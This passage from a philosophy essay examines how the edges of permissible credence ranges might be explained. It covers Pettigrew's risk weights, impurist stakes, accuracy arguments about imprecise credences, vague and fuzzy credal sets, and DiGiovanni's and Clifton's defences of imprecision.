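Pettigrew thinks the permissible range is wide across people, but that one person with fixed weights has a fairly narrow choice. If rationality permits every *α* up to 0.7, any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 is rational for someone. In his example with three possible worlds, a person with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has six permissible priors, one for each way of matching the weights to the worlds. He thinks permissivism is common both across people and for one person, because different priors usually lead to different credences once evidence comes in.

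The claim about one person also helps answer Schultheis's complaint that nobody has explained how 0.3 and 0.7 could be permissible when the credences between them are not. Pettigrew's rule explains this for someone with *α* = 0.7 and no evidence, because every credence between the two has a worse score.

However, the range of priors open to one person becomes much wider as the number of worlds grows. Suppose there are four worlds, in which *X* is true or false and some evidence *E* turns up or doesn't, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The person then has 24 permissible priors. After learning *E*, they could have any of ten credences in *X*, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on their prior. *E* counts in favour of *X* on some of these priors and against it on others. The rule treats all worlds alike, so if *X* is that Jones is guilty and *E* is that his fingerprints are on the knife,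 a person with a given attitude to risk may take the fingerprints as evidence of guilt or of innocence. This is uncomfortably close to the subjective Bayesianism that Forrester rejected as too permissive.

Pettigrew says that the range of permissible credences across people is as wide as the range of permissible attitudes to risk, and that for any coherent credences, some set of weights would permit them. Two limits on the weights have an obvious rationale. Forbidding people to give the best case more weight than the worst would rule out reckless optimism, but it leaves 0.5 as the only permissible credence, as Uniqueness requires. Allowing every attitude to risk would leave people free to gamble as they like, but it permits every credence from 0 to 1. An upper edge of 0.7 requires a limit on *α* of exactly 0.7. Views about reckless gambling might give some independent support for a limit,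 but they would hardly favour 0.7 over 0.71. So Pettigrew's theory explains very well how an attitude to risk leads to a credence, but where the edge falls depends on which attitudes to risk are permissible.

### Practical stakes

A person's practical situation is a more promising source of edges. Unlike an attitude to risk, the fact that someone has an exam tomorrow is not the kind of thing that can be permissible or impermissible.

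In *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism*, Wu (2023) argues that Uniqueness implies purism, the view that if two people are alike in everything relevant to getting at the truth, such as the strength of their evidence and the reliability of their reasoning, then either both are rational in believing a proposition or neither is. Impurists reject purism, usually because they think practical stakes also matter. Wu concludes that they must reject Uniqueness too, and calls the resulting view Impurist Permissivism.

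In one of Wu's examples, two friends go to a bookstore for a copy of Plato's *Republic* and see a sign saying that the second floor is closed. One believes the sign and wants to leave. The other thinks the staff may have forgotten to take it down, and wants to check. Wu doesn't give them different stakes, but we can add some. Suppose a person may believe that the floor is closed only if they would be willing to leave on that basis. Let *c* be how bad it is to climb the stairs, and *m* how bad it is to leave without a book that was available. If the floor is closed with probability *p*, leaving is better when (1 − *p*)*m* < *c*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *c*/*m*.

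If missing the book would be 10 times as bad as climbing the stairs, the threshold is 0.9. If it would be 100 times as bad, perhaps because of an exam, the threshold is 0.99. So if, given the sign, the floor is 95% likely to be closed, the friend with less at stake is permitted to believe that it is closed, but the friend with the exam is not.

Wu argues that impurist views systematically resist White's argument from arbitrariness, and the bookstore case shows why they might. If the stakes settle which attitude is rational for a person, that person has no equally rational alternative to switch to, even though someone with different stakes may rationally have a different attitude. White could object that having an exam doesn't make the floor any more likely to be open. The impurist accepts this but denies that rational belief depends only on what makes a claim more or less likely to be true.

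Impurist Permissivism explains the edge better than the other accounts do. The threshold is at 0.9 rather than 0.91 because of how bad the two mistakes would be, and there is no further question about which stakes are permissible. But the formula gives strange results when little is at stake. If the person hardly wants the book, so that *m* is less than *c*, leaving is better however unlikely it is that the floor is closed. That is no reason to believe that it is closed. So an impurist also needs a minimum of evidence below which no stakes make belief rational, and the position of that minimum needs explaining just as the edges in the other accounts do.

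A more serious limitation is that Wu discusses only outright belief. Both friends can have a credence of 0.95 that the floor is closed, and the exam doesn't explain why a permissible range of credences would stop at one number rather than another. Extending the view to credences looks like a mistake, because the friend with the exam already accounts for the stakes by multiplying the harm of missing the book by a probability of 0.05. If the exam also raised that probability, the friend would be counting the stakes twice.

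### Whether accuracy can favour an imprecise credence

Pettigrew's rule selects precise priors. Someone who wants to explain the edges of a credal set in a similar way needs accuracy to favour imprecise credences at least sometimes. But Schoenfield argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) that accuracy can't require them.

Her argument assumes that each credal set has a single accuracy score in each possible outcome, and that no coherent state of belief is dominated, meaning that no other state is at least as accurate in every outcome and more accurate in some. In the Mystery Coin case, a credence in heads spanning the interval from 0 to 1 has some score if the coin lands heads. Some precise credence has the same score, because precise credences' scores range continuously from the worst possible to the best. Suppose that precise credence is 0.5. The two must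 also tie if the coin lands tails, since otherwise one would dominate the other. So 0.5 is as accurate as the interval whichever way the coin lands, and a person who cares only about accuracy can't be required to have the interval.

Berger and Das point out in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* that this proof works only when there are two possibilities. Someone thinking about the Mystery Coin usually also has views about its bias. With four possibilities, two states can tie in one of them without tying in the other three. The proof also leaves room for imprecise credences that are permitted but not required.

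Berger and Das close most of this gap by assuming that a person's overall accuracy depends only on how accurate their attitude to each proposition is. Given this and some weaker assumptions, they show that for every imprecise state of belief, some precise state is just as accurate, and that precise states dominate many imprecise ones.

An imprecise state can be less accurate than a precise one. Suppose an urn contains red, blue and yellow marbles in completely unknown proportions, and someone's credence in drawing each colour is the whole interval from 0 to 1. If each interval is as accurate as a credence of 0.5, as with the coin, the three together have a total Brier inaccuracy of 0.75 whichever colour is drawn. The principle of indifference assigns each colour a credence of 1/3, which gives a total of about 0.67, so its credences are certain to be more accurate than the maximal intervals.

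A defender of imprecise credences could object to scoring the colours separately. Each member of the credal set gives the three colours probabilities that add up to 1, and the three intervals leave this out, just as the separate intervals for blue and yellow did in Ellsberg's urn. The objection is reasonable, but the defender would still need a way of evaluating the whole set that gives it a better score. Berger and Das consider several replies that reject their assumptions, and they argue that none can easily succeed.

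Carr shows in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* that different assumptions can favour imprecision, although she doubts that it is ever required. She measures how close a credence is to the chance rather than to the truth, and gives each credal set two scores, one for its closest member and one for its furthest. A person should first reject any set that another dominates by the closest-member score and then, among the sets that remain, any that another dominates by the furthest-member score.

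In her example, a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The table gives the inaccuracy for each chance in turn, measured as squared distance from that chance.

| Credence in heads | Closest member | Furthest member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0, 0.09 | 0.09, 0, 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.36 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.49, 0.16, 0.49 |

The first step rules out 0.5 and the second rules out the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 survives, in line with the Chance Grounding Thesis. But this depends on the order of the steps, since 0.5 would win if the furthest member came first. Carr also notes that if we measured closeness to the truth and averaged the two scores, the midpoint of an interval would always beat the interval. She thinks choices like these are inevitably stipulations. Even if we accept her rule, the edges are at 0.2 and 0.8 only because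 those are the lowest and highest chances the evidence leaves open, so the rule doesn't help with evidence that rules out no definite chances.

Carr also discusses a proposal by Jason Konek in which the width of a person's credal set depends on how much they value getting close to the truth compared with avoiding error. She objects that this makes the degree of imprecision depend on the person's values rather than on how informative their evidence is. The proposal also leaves open which values are permissible.

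*Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* gives a different reply to the accuracy arguments: they fail if imprecise credences are indeterminate ones. A rational person can have many different values that concern only truth, and the paper uses this to explain how someone who cares only about truth can end up with an indeterminate credence. For a simple example using Pettigrew's rule, suppose Ann has no evidence about *X* and no settled attitude to risk, but her weight on the best case is definitely between 0.6 and 0.7. Her credal set then consists of the numbers from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7.

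This explains why Ann's set stops at 0.7. She wouldn't give the best case any more weight than that, and she needn't think anyone who would is irrational. But the explanation is about Ann's values, and it doesn't show that *X* calls for an imprecise credence from anyone else. Joyce wanted the evidence to require imprecision, but someone with Ann's evidence and a settled weight of 0.65 would have a precise credence of 0.65 or 0.35.

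## Ranges with vague edges

Most accounts of edges try to explain why an edge falls at an exact point. Another reply is that there is no exact point, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If the credence in toothpaste runs from about 0.2 to about 0.8, nobody has to explain why it stops at 0.8 rather than 0.80001.

Credal sets as they stand don't allow for this, because each probability function is either in the set or outside it.

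### Why credal sets are too precise

Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, considers how confident you are that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No single number describes your confidence down to the millionth decimal place. Defenders of credal sets agree and offer an interval instead. But then the upper edge has to be an exact number, such as 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121, and Rinard finds each as arbitrary as a single number would be. Leaving gaps in the set wouldn't help, because a set with gaps still has an exact least upper bound.

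She traces the problem to vagueness by comparing the clover with a series of coins, each less likely to land heads than the one before. You are surely more confident that a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads will land heads than that you will find the clover, but you aren't more confident that a two-tailed coin will. Between these, there doesn't seem to be a last coin for which you are more confident of heads than of finding the clover. So "more confident of this coin than of the clover" has borderline cases, as "tall" does.

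According to supervaluationism, the most popular theory of vagueness, a sentence with a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. Some defenders of credal sets likewise treat each function in a set as one acceptable way of making the person's state of belief precise. If every function gives the clover a probability below 0.9, then you are determinately more confident of the 0.9 coin than of the clover. If the clover's probability is below 0.0001 on some functions but not others, it is indeterminate whether you are more confident of the 0.0001 coin.

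This removes the sharp line between "more confident" and "not more confident", but it draws a new one between "determinately more confident" and "indeterminate". Philosophers call this the problem of higher-order vagueness, and Rinard considers the exact edge of a credal set an instance of it.

The usual repairs each leave a sharp line somewhere. We could add borderline cases of being borderline, borderline cases of those, and so on without end, but there would still be a sharp line between the coins that aren't borderline at any level and the rest. We could say that claims are true to some degree between 0 and 1, but then there would be a sharp line between degree 1 and everything below it. Or we could follow Schoenfield's 2012 work and say that you may be neither more confident, less confident, nor equally confident, but that also requires an exact point where you stop being more confident.

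According to Rinard, the problem is that all these theories sort every coin into one of two groups, those for which the comparison is as true as any claim could be and those for which it isn't. Anyone who wants no sharp lines must deny that every coin belongs to one group or the other. She calls this principle Insurmountable Unclassifiability, and means it as a claim about beliefs themselves rather than about our ability to describe them. Accepting it is a major concession, because it requires giving up the law of classical logic that every claim is either true or not. Rinard doesn't supply a replacement logic. She concludes only that a theory of vagueness must include this principle if it is to avoid sharp lines.

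If the principle is true, no description of someone's beliefs can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. A theory with only belief, disbelief and suspended judgment is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between beliefs held with different confidence. A single number is specific but inaccurate, and so is an interval if we take its endpoints literally.

Rinard therefore proposes a weaker way of using intervals. An interval accurately describes your attitude to the clover if you are more confident of the clover than of anything to which you give a credence below the interval, and less confident of it than of anything to which you give a credence above the interval. This condition doesn't cover credences inside the interval. The intervals from 0 to 1, from 0 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.5 all accurately describe Rinard's own attitude, with increasing specificity. But there is no narrowest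 accurate interval, because its upper end would be a sharp line of the kind she denies.

One might try to force a sharp line by reading someone a series of intervals, each slightly narrower than the last, and asking whether each is accurate. It seems they must stop saying "yes" somewhere. Rinard replies that this assumes there is always a fact about whether they said "yes". They could answer with sounds that gradually change from "yes" to "no", or announce that red means "yes" and then hold up cards that run from red to orange.

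On Rinard's weaker reading, the end of an interval needs no explanation, because whoever is describing Ann's beliefs chose the interval and could have chosen a wider one. The same is true of the intervals that an interviewer draws up after a few questions. But Joyce wanted to know which state of belief the evidence about the bag requires. Rinard's notation can describe both Ann's vague state and one that reaches up to about 0.95, but if only Ann's is rational, the notation doesn't explain why.

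### Lyon's fuzzy credal sets

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, argues that rational credences are often vague because the evidence is. In an urn like Ellsberg's, with 100 balls of which 30 are black and the rest red or blue, the credence in drawing blue runs from 0 to 0.7. But if we hear only that *about* 30 balls are black, an upper edge at exactly 0.7 seems wrong, and so does any other exact edge. Lyon thinks most everyday evidence is like this, since so much of it comes from other people, who speak in vague terms. (He assumes, without arguing for it, that the character of a credence should match the character of the evidence.)

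Intervals can still be useful as imperfect models. Lyon borrows David Christensen's example of describing a lake by the latitudes of its northern and southern ends. The lake has no exact ends, but two latitudes describe it much better than one latitude in the middle. Patrick Maher objected that credences are often far more blurred than lakes, as with the credence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy. Lyon takes this as a reason to look for better models.

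His own model is a fuzzy credal set, to which each probability function belongs to some degree between 0 and 1. He represents his credence in rain with the curve of a Beta distribution with parameters 21 and 6, which peaks at 0.8. If we scale the curve so that the peak has degree 1, a credence of 0.7 belongs to degree 0.53, 0.69 to degree 0.46, and 0.5 to a degree below 0.01. Membership decreases gradually on either side of the peak, with no cutoff between 0.69 and 0.7 or anywhere else between 0 and 1.

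Lyon admits that there is a "huge degree of arbitrariness" in this choice, because his evidence doesn't distinguish a second parameter of 6 from one of 6.1. The change would move the peak from 0.8 to about 0.797. If we took the curve literally, it would be harder to justify than an interval, since it gives an exact degree to every number on the scale, while an interval has only two exact ends. Lyon replies that nobody should take it literally, because it is another imperfect model, though one that represents the blur better than an interval does.

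Rinard had already objected that fuzzy sets give no good answer to which number is the lowest with any membership. This does little harm in Lyon's example, because every credence strictly between 0 and 1 has some membership. Lyon also thinks this affects belief inertia. As evidence for rain comes in, the fuzzy credence still covers the whole scale, but its peak moves towards 1 and the curve narrows, so the person has learned something.

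However, a person with no evidence needs a curve to start from. Lyon says a flat curve would never move and any other curve looks arbitrary, so he concludes that someone with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it at all. But that person must get some curve when the first piece of evidence arrives, and has no earlier curve to update. Lyon acknowledges that he has no account of how to match a credence to the evidence.

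### A test on aggregated estimates

If an interval describes the spread of a vague credence and a single number describes its centre, then asking people for both should be more informative than asking for either alone. Lyon tested this with 350 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They answered 30 questions about events due within a month, on topics including economics, politics, album sales and the Academy Awards. For each event they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess.

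Lyon then combined the answers in three ways. The first was a plain average of the best guesses. The second was a weighted average, in which each best guess had a weight of 1 minus the width of the person's interval. Suppose Ann's best guess is 0.8 with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and Ben's is 0.4 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.7. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so the weighted average is about 0.67, while the plain average is 0.6. The third used the same weights but replaced the best guesses with the midpoints of the intervals.

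The table shows how much the two weighted methods improved on the plain average, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Less absolute error | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted best guesses | 4.0% (2.2 to 5.8) | 7.6% (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Weighted midpoints | 2.6% (0.5 to 4.6) | 4.8% (0.8 to 8.8) |

So people's intervals added useful information to their best guesses, and the best guesses added some to the midpoints. Lyon concludes that credences have more structure than either a number or an interval represents. But people with precise credences could also produce these results by giving wider intervals when they have less evidence or doubt their own judgment. Nobody in the experiment chose a membership curve, and Lyon suggests asking people to do so as the next step.

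The experiment also gives no reason to think that the ends of an interval have to be exactly right. If Ann had said 0.91 instead of 0.9, her weight would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.79, and the weighted average would hardly have changed.

### Mahtani on the word "credence"

In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani (2019) leaves the model unchanged and proposes that the word "credence" is vague. Her example is the proposition that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in the kitchen cupboard. If a bookmaker forced you to name odds, you might say 0.352, but you could just as easily say 0.353. With a fair coin, by contrast, you would say 0.5 every time.

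Mahtani compares this with a resting heart rate, which is the rate at which your heart would beat if you were at rest. You could rest by lying down in a cool room or by sitting up in a warm one, and the rate would differ slightly. A doctor can still use the figure, and it is certainly between 20 and 200 beats a minute. Mahtani thinks that you still have a resting heart rate, but that it is vague what that rate is. She says the same of your credence about the sardines.

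She then applies supervaluationism to the word "credence". Each acceptable way of making it precise assigns one number to every combination of a person, a time and a proposition. On one of them your credence in the sardines is 0.352, and on another it is 0.353. "You have a precise credence in the sardines" is true on all of them, so it is true. But no statement that your credence is a particular number is true on all of them. On this view, the traditional theory that rational people have precise credences is therefore true, without implying that there is a number anyone could pick out.

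Mahtani's view has an advantage over credal sets when we compare people. Suppose Ann's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.7. Ann is more confident than Ben if we compare the upper edges, Ben is more confident if we compare the lower edges, and neither is if we require one whole interval to lie above the other. Defenders of credal sets have to add a rule to settle this. On Mahtani's view, each way of making "credence" precise gives Ann and Ben one number each, and Ann is more confident than Ben if her number is higher however we make it precise.

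Rinard pointed out that supervaluationism also has a sharp line, between the acceptable and unacceptable ways of making a word precise. Supervaluationists often reply that "acceptable" is vague too. Mahtani argues that they can accommodate higher-order vagueness in a way that defenders of credal sets can't. That seems plausible, because defenders of credal sets replace a person's number with a definite mathematical object, which either contains a given function or doesn't. Rinard would probably still object that there is a sharp line between claims that are true at every level and all other claims.

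Mahtani's view also suggests that the blurred range comes from the odds you would name if forced to. If those odds fall between about 0.3 and 0.4, that presumably explains why 0.35 is an acceptable value for your credence and 0.9 isn't. But the odds you would name are a fact about you and don't bear on what it is rational to believe about the sardines. Someone who would name odds around 0.9 has an equally vague credence there. Mahtani mentions Joyce's complaint that the evidence doesn't justify any particular number, but her account is about which credence a person has.

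Carr applies the same theory of vagueness to the question of which credence is rational. On one view she describes, exactly one precise credence is rational on any evidence, but when the evidence is murky it is indeterminate which one. In her example, you promise someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and they turn up in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but it doesn't follow that you must pay in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 somewhere near them. Likewise, if it is indeterminate which precise credence you are required to have, that doesn't mean you are required to have an indeterminate credence.

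The example works well against people who infer imprecise credences directly from murky evidence. But it still leaves an edge between the credences in toothpaste that are candidates for the rational one and those, such as 0.999, that are not. A defender of this view would have to say that this edge is vague, and could then be asked what explains its rough location.

### Sharp edges that nobody can find

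Epistemicists about vagueness, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we can't know where they are. On their view, one hair makes the difference between being bald and not bald, but nobody can find out which. An epistemicist about ranges of credence could say that the range for the bag ends at some exact point, perhaps 0.7931, and that it looks blurred only because we don't know where that point is. This keeps classical logic and credal sets as they are.

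The view explains why we can't say where the edge is, but as Forrester pointed out, it doesn't explain why the edge is there. If the edge is at 0.7931, our inability to find it doesn't support its being there. The view also doesn't resolve Castro and Hart's dilemma about starting credences, because the dilemma concerns what supports a starting set, not whether anyone can identify it.

Epistemicists say that the boundary of "bald" depends in some complicated way on how people use the word. This is a poor model for the edge of a credal set. If the edge depended on how people use the word "rational", a slight change in English usage would move it from 0.7931 to 0.7932, even though English usage has no bearing on whether to expect toothpaste.

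### Carr's collapse argument

Carr argues that people who believe in required imprecision can't make the edges of their credal sets vague without giving up the view. Her argument has four steps:

1. Membership in an ordinary set is all or nothing, so a vague credal set needs something more, such as weights. Functions in the middle get more weight, and functions near the edges get less.
2. Once we have weights, the set is redundant, because the functions outside it are simply those with zero weight.
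3. The weights are supposed to represent how compatible each function is with the evidence. But a rational person already has credences about what the evidence supports, and those credences can do the same job.
4. So the weights are just the person's credences about which credences the evidence supports, and the vague imprecise view is a complicated way of describing someone with precise credences.

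Weights also produce a single number to act on. Suppose the set for the bag has only three members, which give toothpaste 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Carr notes that a person could then use the average to maximize expected utility, which avoids the difficulty of finding a good decision rule for imprecise credences.

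The result depends on the weights. If we change them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average becomes 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.53. Someone offered a 52p ticket that pays £1 if the next object is toothpaste should buy it under the second set of weights and refuse it under the first. Nothing about two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish seems to favour one set of weights over the other, so the complaint that Joyce and his allies made about single credences applies equally to the weights.

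They could respond by allowing several weightings at once. If the weight on 0.8 can be anything from 0.25 to 0.3, with any increase taken from the weight on 0.2, the average runs from 0.5 to 0.53. But this is again an imprecise credence with two sharp edges, and they would have to explain why the weight stops at 0.3. If we put no limits on the weights, the average can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, which is the range we started with.

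Carr doesn't try to justify any particular weights. As with the Mystery Coin, she declines to say which credence is rational, because answering would undermine a theory on which people should be unsure about this. She mentions a principle that would connect the two levels, namely that a person's credence should be the average of the credences they think might be rational, weighted by how likely they think each one is to be rational. But she doesn't rely on this principle and points out that it gives little guidance, because people can also be unsure whether their weights are rational.

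### Whether the weights are credences

Lyon rejects the step from weights to higher-order credences. He says a degree of membership isn't a person's uncertainty about whether a function is the right one, even though the mathematics is the same. A reddish-orange shade may be red to degree 0.5, and someone looking straight at it can know this without being uncertain about its colour. Similarly, a credence of 0.7 might belong to Lyon's credence in rain to degree 0.53 without anyone being 53% confident of anything.

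The difference can affect the numbers. If the rain curve represented credences about which credence is rational, Lyon's credence under the averaging principle should be 21/27, or about 0.78. He instead uses the peak, at 0.8, to summarize where his credence is. The gap between the peak and the average would be larger with a more lopsided curve.

Carr allows that the two states of mind may differ fundamentally, and says that she hasn't left her opponents without a reply. They have another reply, which starts from her own observation that Joyce's credal sets contain functions nobody may rationally adopt. Someone who agrees with Joyce could be certain that 0.5 is an irrational credence in toothpaste, and that every other precise credence is too. Their credences about which precise credence is rational would all be zero, so they couldn't be the weights. Carr would have to find another proposition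 for the weights to be credences in, such as one about which function fits the evidence best, and Joyce could deny that any function does.

So the collapse isn't inevitable, but to avoid it, Lyon and others who use degrees of membership need to say what those degrees are, if not credences, and how they should affect decisions. If a function with degree 0.9 should influence a choice more than one with degree 0.1, the degrees play much the same role as probabilities. If they don't influence choices, it is hard to see what the curve adds to an interval.

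Defenders of imprecise credences also reply that averaging discards information. Someone who averages the three members and gets 0.5 ranks toothpaste equally with a fair coin, although nothing favoured the weights that produced this ranking. The lack of a favoured weighting is part of the person's situation, but 0.5 doesn't reflect it.

Carr can answer part of this, since two people who both have a credence of 0.5 can differ in their other credences. Someone who knew nothing about a coin's bias will become more confident of heads after it lands heads three times in a row, but someone who knew it was fair won't. Someone with the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 can also keep them as credences about what the evidence supports, so averaging doesn't erase them.

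But the average doesn't reflect the lack of any reason for using those weights rather than 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Carr's thinker may be unsure which weights are rational, and have further credences about that. If they average at that level too, they get another single number and another exact ranking of toothpaste against coins of every bias. However many levels of uncertainty they add, they still have a view about whether toothpaste is more likely than heads on a coin with a 0.52 chance of heads. So Carr can represent a great deal of doubt with precise credences, but not the attitude that Joyce and his allies think the bag calls for. Their original disagreement with Carr is about whether anyone should have that attitude.

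### What still needs an explanation

Calling an edge vague rejects the demand for an exact cutoff, but it doesn't explain why the borderline cases are where they are. Suppose two people agree that the upper edge for the bag is vague, but one thinks the borderline cases lie around 0.8 and the other thinks around 0.6. They still have to explain why the borderline cases lie around one value rather than the other, even though neither has to explain the difference between 0.8 and 0.80001.

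Vague edges can have such an explanation. In Lyon's urn with about 30 black balls, the permissible credences in blue stop around 0.7 because about 70 of the 100 balls aren't black. This edge is as principled as the one in Ellsberg's urn, only less exact. An exact edge at 0.7931 that nobody can explain is less principled.

Vagueness makes the demand easier to meet, because the explanation only has to be as exact as the edge. In the bag case, two of the first three objects were toothpaste, so a credence of 0.01 looks too low. The jellyfish suggests that the stranger isn't just carrying toothpaste, so 0.99 looks too high. These are reasons that bear on what to believe, and they explain why the range leaves out both ends of the scale. But they don't explain why the borderline cases lie around 0.8 rather than 0.7, and someone who insists that the edge is around 0.8 still needs a reason for that.

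## Whether partly arbitrary edges are good enough for belief and decision

Someone who can't explain why the range for the bag stops around 0.8 rather than 0.7 could admit that the endpoint is partly arbitrary and say that a single number would be worse. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who write about how altruists should act under deep uncertainty, defend imprecise credences this way. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) grants that the endpoints of an interval look arbitrary, but argues that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't mean we might as well make all of them arbitrarily.

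The defence of intervals works better if we count unsupported comparisons rather than numbers that need explaining, since an interval has two endpoints and a precise credence is only one number. Suppose the three objects from the bag give us reason to think that toothpaste is more likely than an event with a chance of 0.05 and less likely than one with a chance of 0.9, but no reason for any comparison in between. Someone with a precise credence of 0.5 still compares toothpaste with all the events in between, so their unsupported comparisons cover 85% of the scale. If they had the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, their unsupported comparisons would cover only 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.9, which is 15% of the scale.

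The result doesn't depend much on exactly which comparisons the reasons support. Suppose they support comparisons only with probabilities below 0.15 and above 0.7. The interval from 0.1 to 0.8 is then too wide and leaves out supported comparisons over 15% of the scale, but the precise credence still includes unsupported ones over 55%. So we can know that an interval is better than a precise credence by this measure without knowing where the interval should stop. The measure assumes that making a comparison without a reason for it is a mistake, which many of DiGiovanni's critics doubt.

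### Arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary descriptions

A reader of DiGiovanni's post objected that the line between credences that go into the set and credences that don't seems arbitrary, and asked how much justification is enough. In reply, DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. Epistemic arbitrariness is in the belief itself. We set our credences by applying principles we endorse, such as fitting the evidence and preferring simpler hypotheses, and we are epistemically arbitrary if we go beyond those principles. Formalization arbitrariness arises only when we write the belief down. If the belief is vague, any exact interval will have sharp edges that the belief doesn't have.

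On this view, an interval with slightly arbitrary ends can still describe a belief well. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 0.4 to 0.7. The lowest credence function gives rain odds of 2 to 3, so evidence that favours rain by a factor of 1.5 would raise every function to at least 0.5. Lowering every function to 0.5 or less would take evidence against rain by a factor of about 2.3. So this person needs less evidence to be convinced that rain is more likely than not than to be convinced of the opposite. That would still be true if they had written 0.42 to 0.71, which gives factors of about 1.4 and 2.4.

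This answer covers the difference between 0.8 and 0.80001, but an edge near 0.8 and an edge near 0.6 still express different beliefs about the bag. By DiGiovanni's own definition, choosing between these beliefs is epistemically arbitrary unless some principle favours one.

DiGiovanni's principle is that a credence should be narrow in proportion to the weight of the evidence and to how much guidance principles like simplicity give. He says this isn't objective. The post's appendix, mostly Clifton's work, gives an example of how simplicity might produce a range. Solomonoff induction is a formal method that writes each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit of program length. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a contrived enough language, the hypothesis that all emeralds will turn blue tomorrow is simpler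 than the hypothesis that they will stay green. If several languages seem equally natural, even an ideal reasoner could keep one prior for each.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and that in every natural language the program for the first is between 3 and 6 bits shorter. The odds on the first are then between 8 to 1 and 64 to 1, which means a credence between about 0.89 and 0.98. If we admit one more language, in which the program is only 2 bits shorter, the lower edge drops to 0.8. So we can explain where the range comes from, but its edge depends on which languages we exclude as too silly. One reader replied that we must pick the language before seeing any data, and that a silly language takes a long program to define. This makes it harder to abuse silly languages, but we could still pick any of several sensible ones.

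### The friend who says 0.50496847

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, asks us to imagine a friend who thinks for a moment about tomorrow's weather and puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton suggests that one in a thousand is about the finest precision anyone could justify. But the friend can defend the extra decimals with the usual arguments for precise credences:

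- People who guess more decimals do better on average than people who don't.
- Leaving out decimals that occur to you throws away information.
- People with imprecise credences can be money-pumped, that is, led through a series of trades that leaves them certain to be worse off.
- Without exact credences, we end up as radical sceptics, or with everything permissible.
- Declining to guess the next decimal is just giving up.

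Clifton thinks that if these arguments don't persuade us to keep the eighth decimal place in our credences, they can't show that credences have to be precise, and we only need to discuss how imprecise credences should be.

One reader answered that 0.5 is just as precise as 0.50496847, since both are single numbers, and that the two are almost equally accurate. On this view, the longer number is silly because it suggests that the friend's opinion is extremely stable, as if the number were the average of a distribution with half its weight between 0.50496846 and 0.50496848. The number 0.5 could come from a distribution with half its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Another reader said that precise credences describe an ideal reasoner, whom we should approximate as well as we can.

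The first reader is right that the friend's answer would be misleading in conversation, but that doesn't explain everything wrong with it. Suppose a coin has a 0.502 chance of heads. The friend thinks rain is more likely than heads, while someone whose credence is exactly 0.5 thinks rain is less likely. Neither seems to have any reason for their view, however they express it. If people who say "0.5" don't have a view about this coin, they already have the kind of credence Clifton recommends.

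However, the example supports only slight imprecision. Someone can refuse to go beyond the third decimal and still think that a range of 0.1 to 0.8 is far too wide. Clifton wants to allow severe imprecision about how our actions affect the universe as a whole, which needs a separate argument. A friend whose credence in rain ran from 0.40318842 to 0.60771205 would also be at least as silly. Clifton can say that those decimals belong only to the description, but a defender of precise credences who thinks that "credence" is a vague word, as Mahtani does, can say the same about 0.50496847.

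### What the critics ask

The reader who asked how much justification is enough wasn't satisfied with DiGiovanni's two kinds of arbitrariness. Preferring simpler hypotheses gives us a solid reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, while a hunch about how to weigh conflicting considerations is much weaker. But both apply intuition to questions that partly resemble ones where it has worked before. The reader asked what non-arbitrary standard allows the preference for simplicity to narrow a credence but doesn't allow the hunch to do so.

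DiGiovanni replied that the two intuitions serve different purposes. When we choose basic principles of reasoning, we can rely only on what we endorse on reflection. But a hunch about the world is worth following only if we have reason to think it tracks the facts. This distinguishes principles from hunches but leaves open how reliable a hunch has to be, and hunches can be fairly reliable. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points out that forecasters who give precise probabilities on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance.

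DiGiovanni answers that withholding a number differs from picking one at random, so beating chance doesn't show that precise forecasts are better than imprecise ones. He also says he knows of no evidence that forecasters benefit from using arbitrarily many decimal places, and that forecasters' record may not carry over to very different questions. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead.

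These replies limit Lewis's argument, but a forecasting record could still help to explain how wide a range should be. If a forecaster's second decimal place has been informative on hundreds of similar questions, a range from 0.1 to 0.8 on the next one would ignore that information. Nobody has a record of guessing what strangers will pull out of their bags, though, and even with a record we would have to decide which questions are similar enough.

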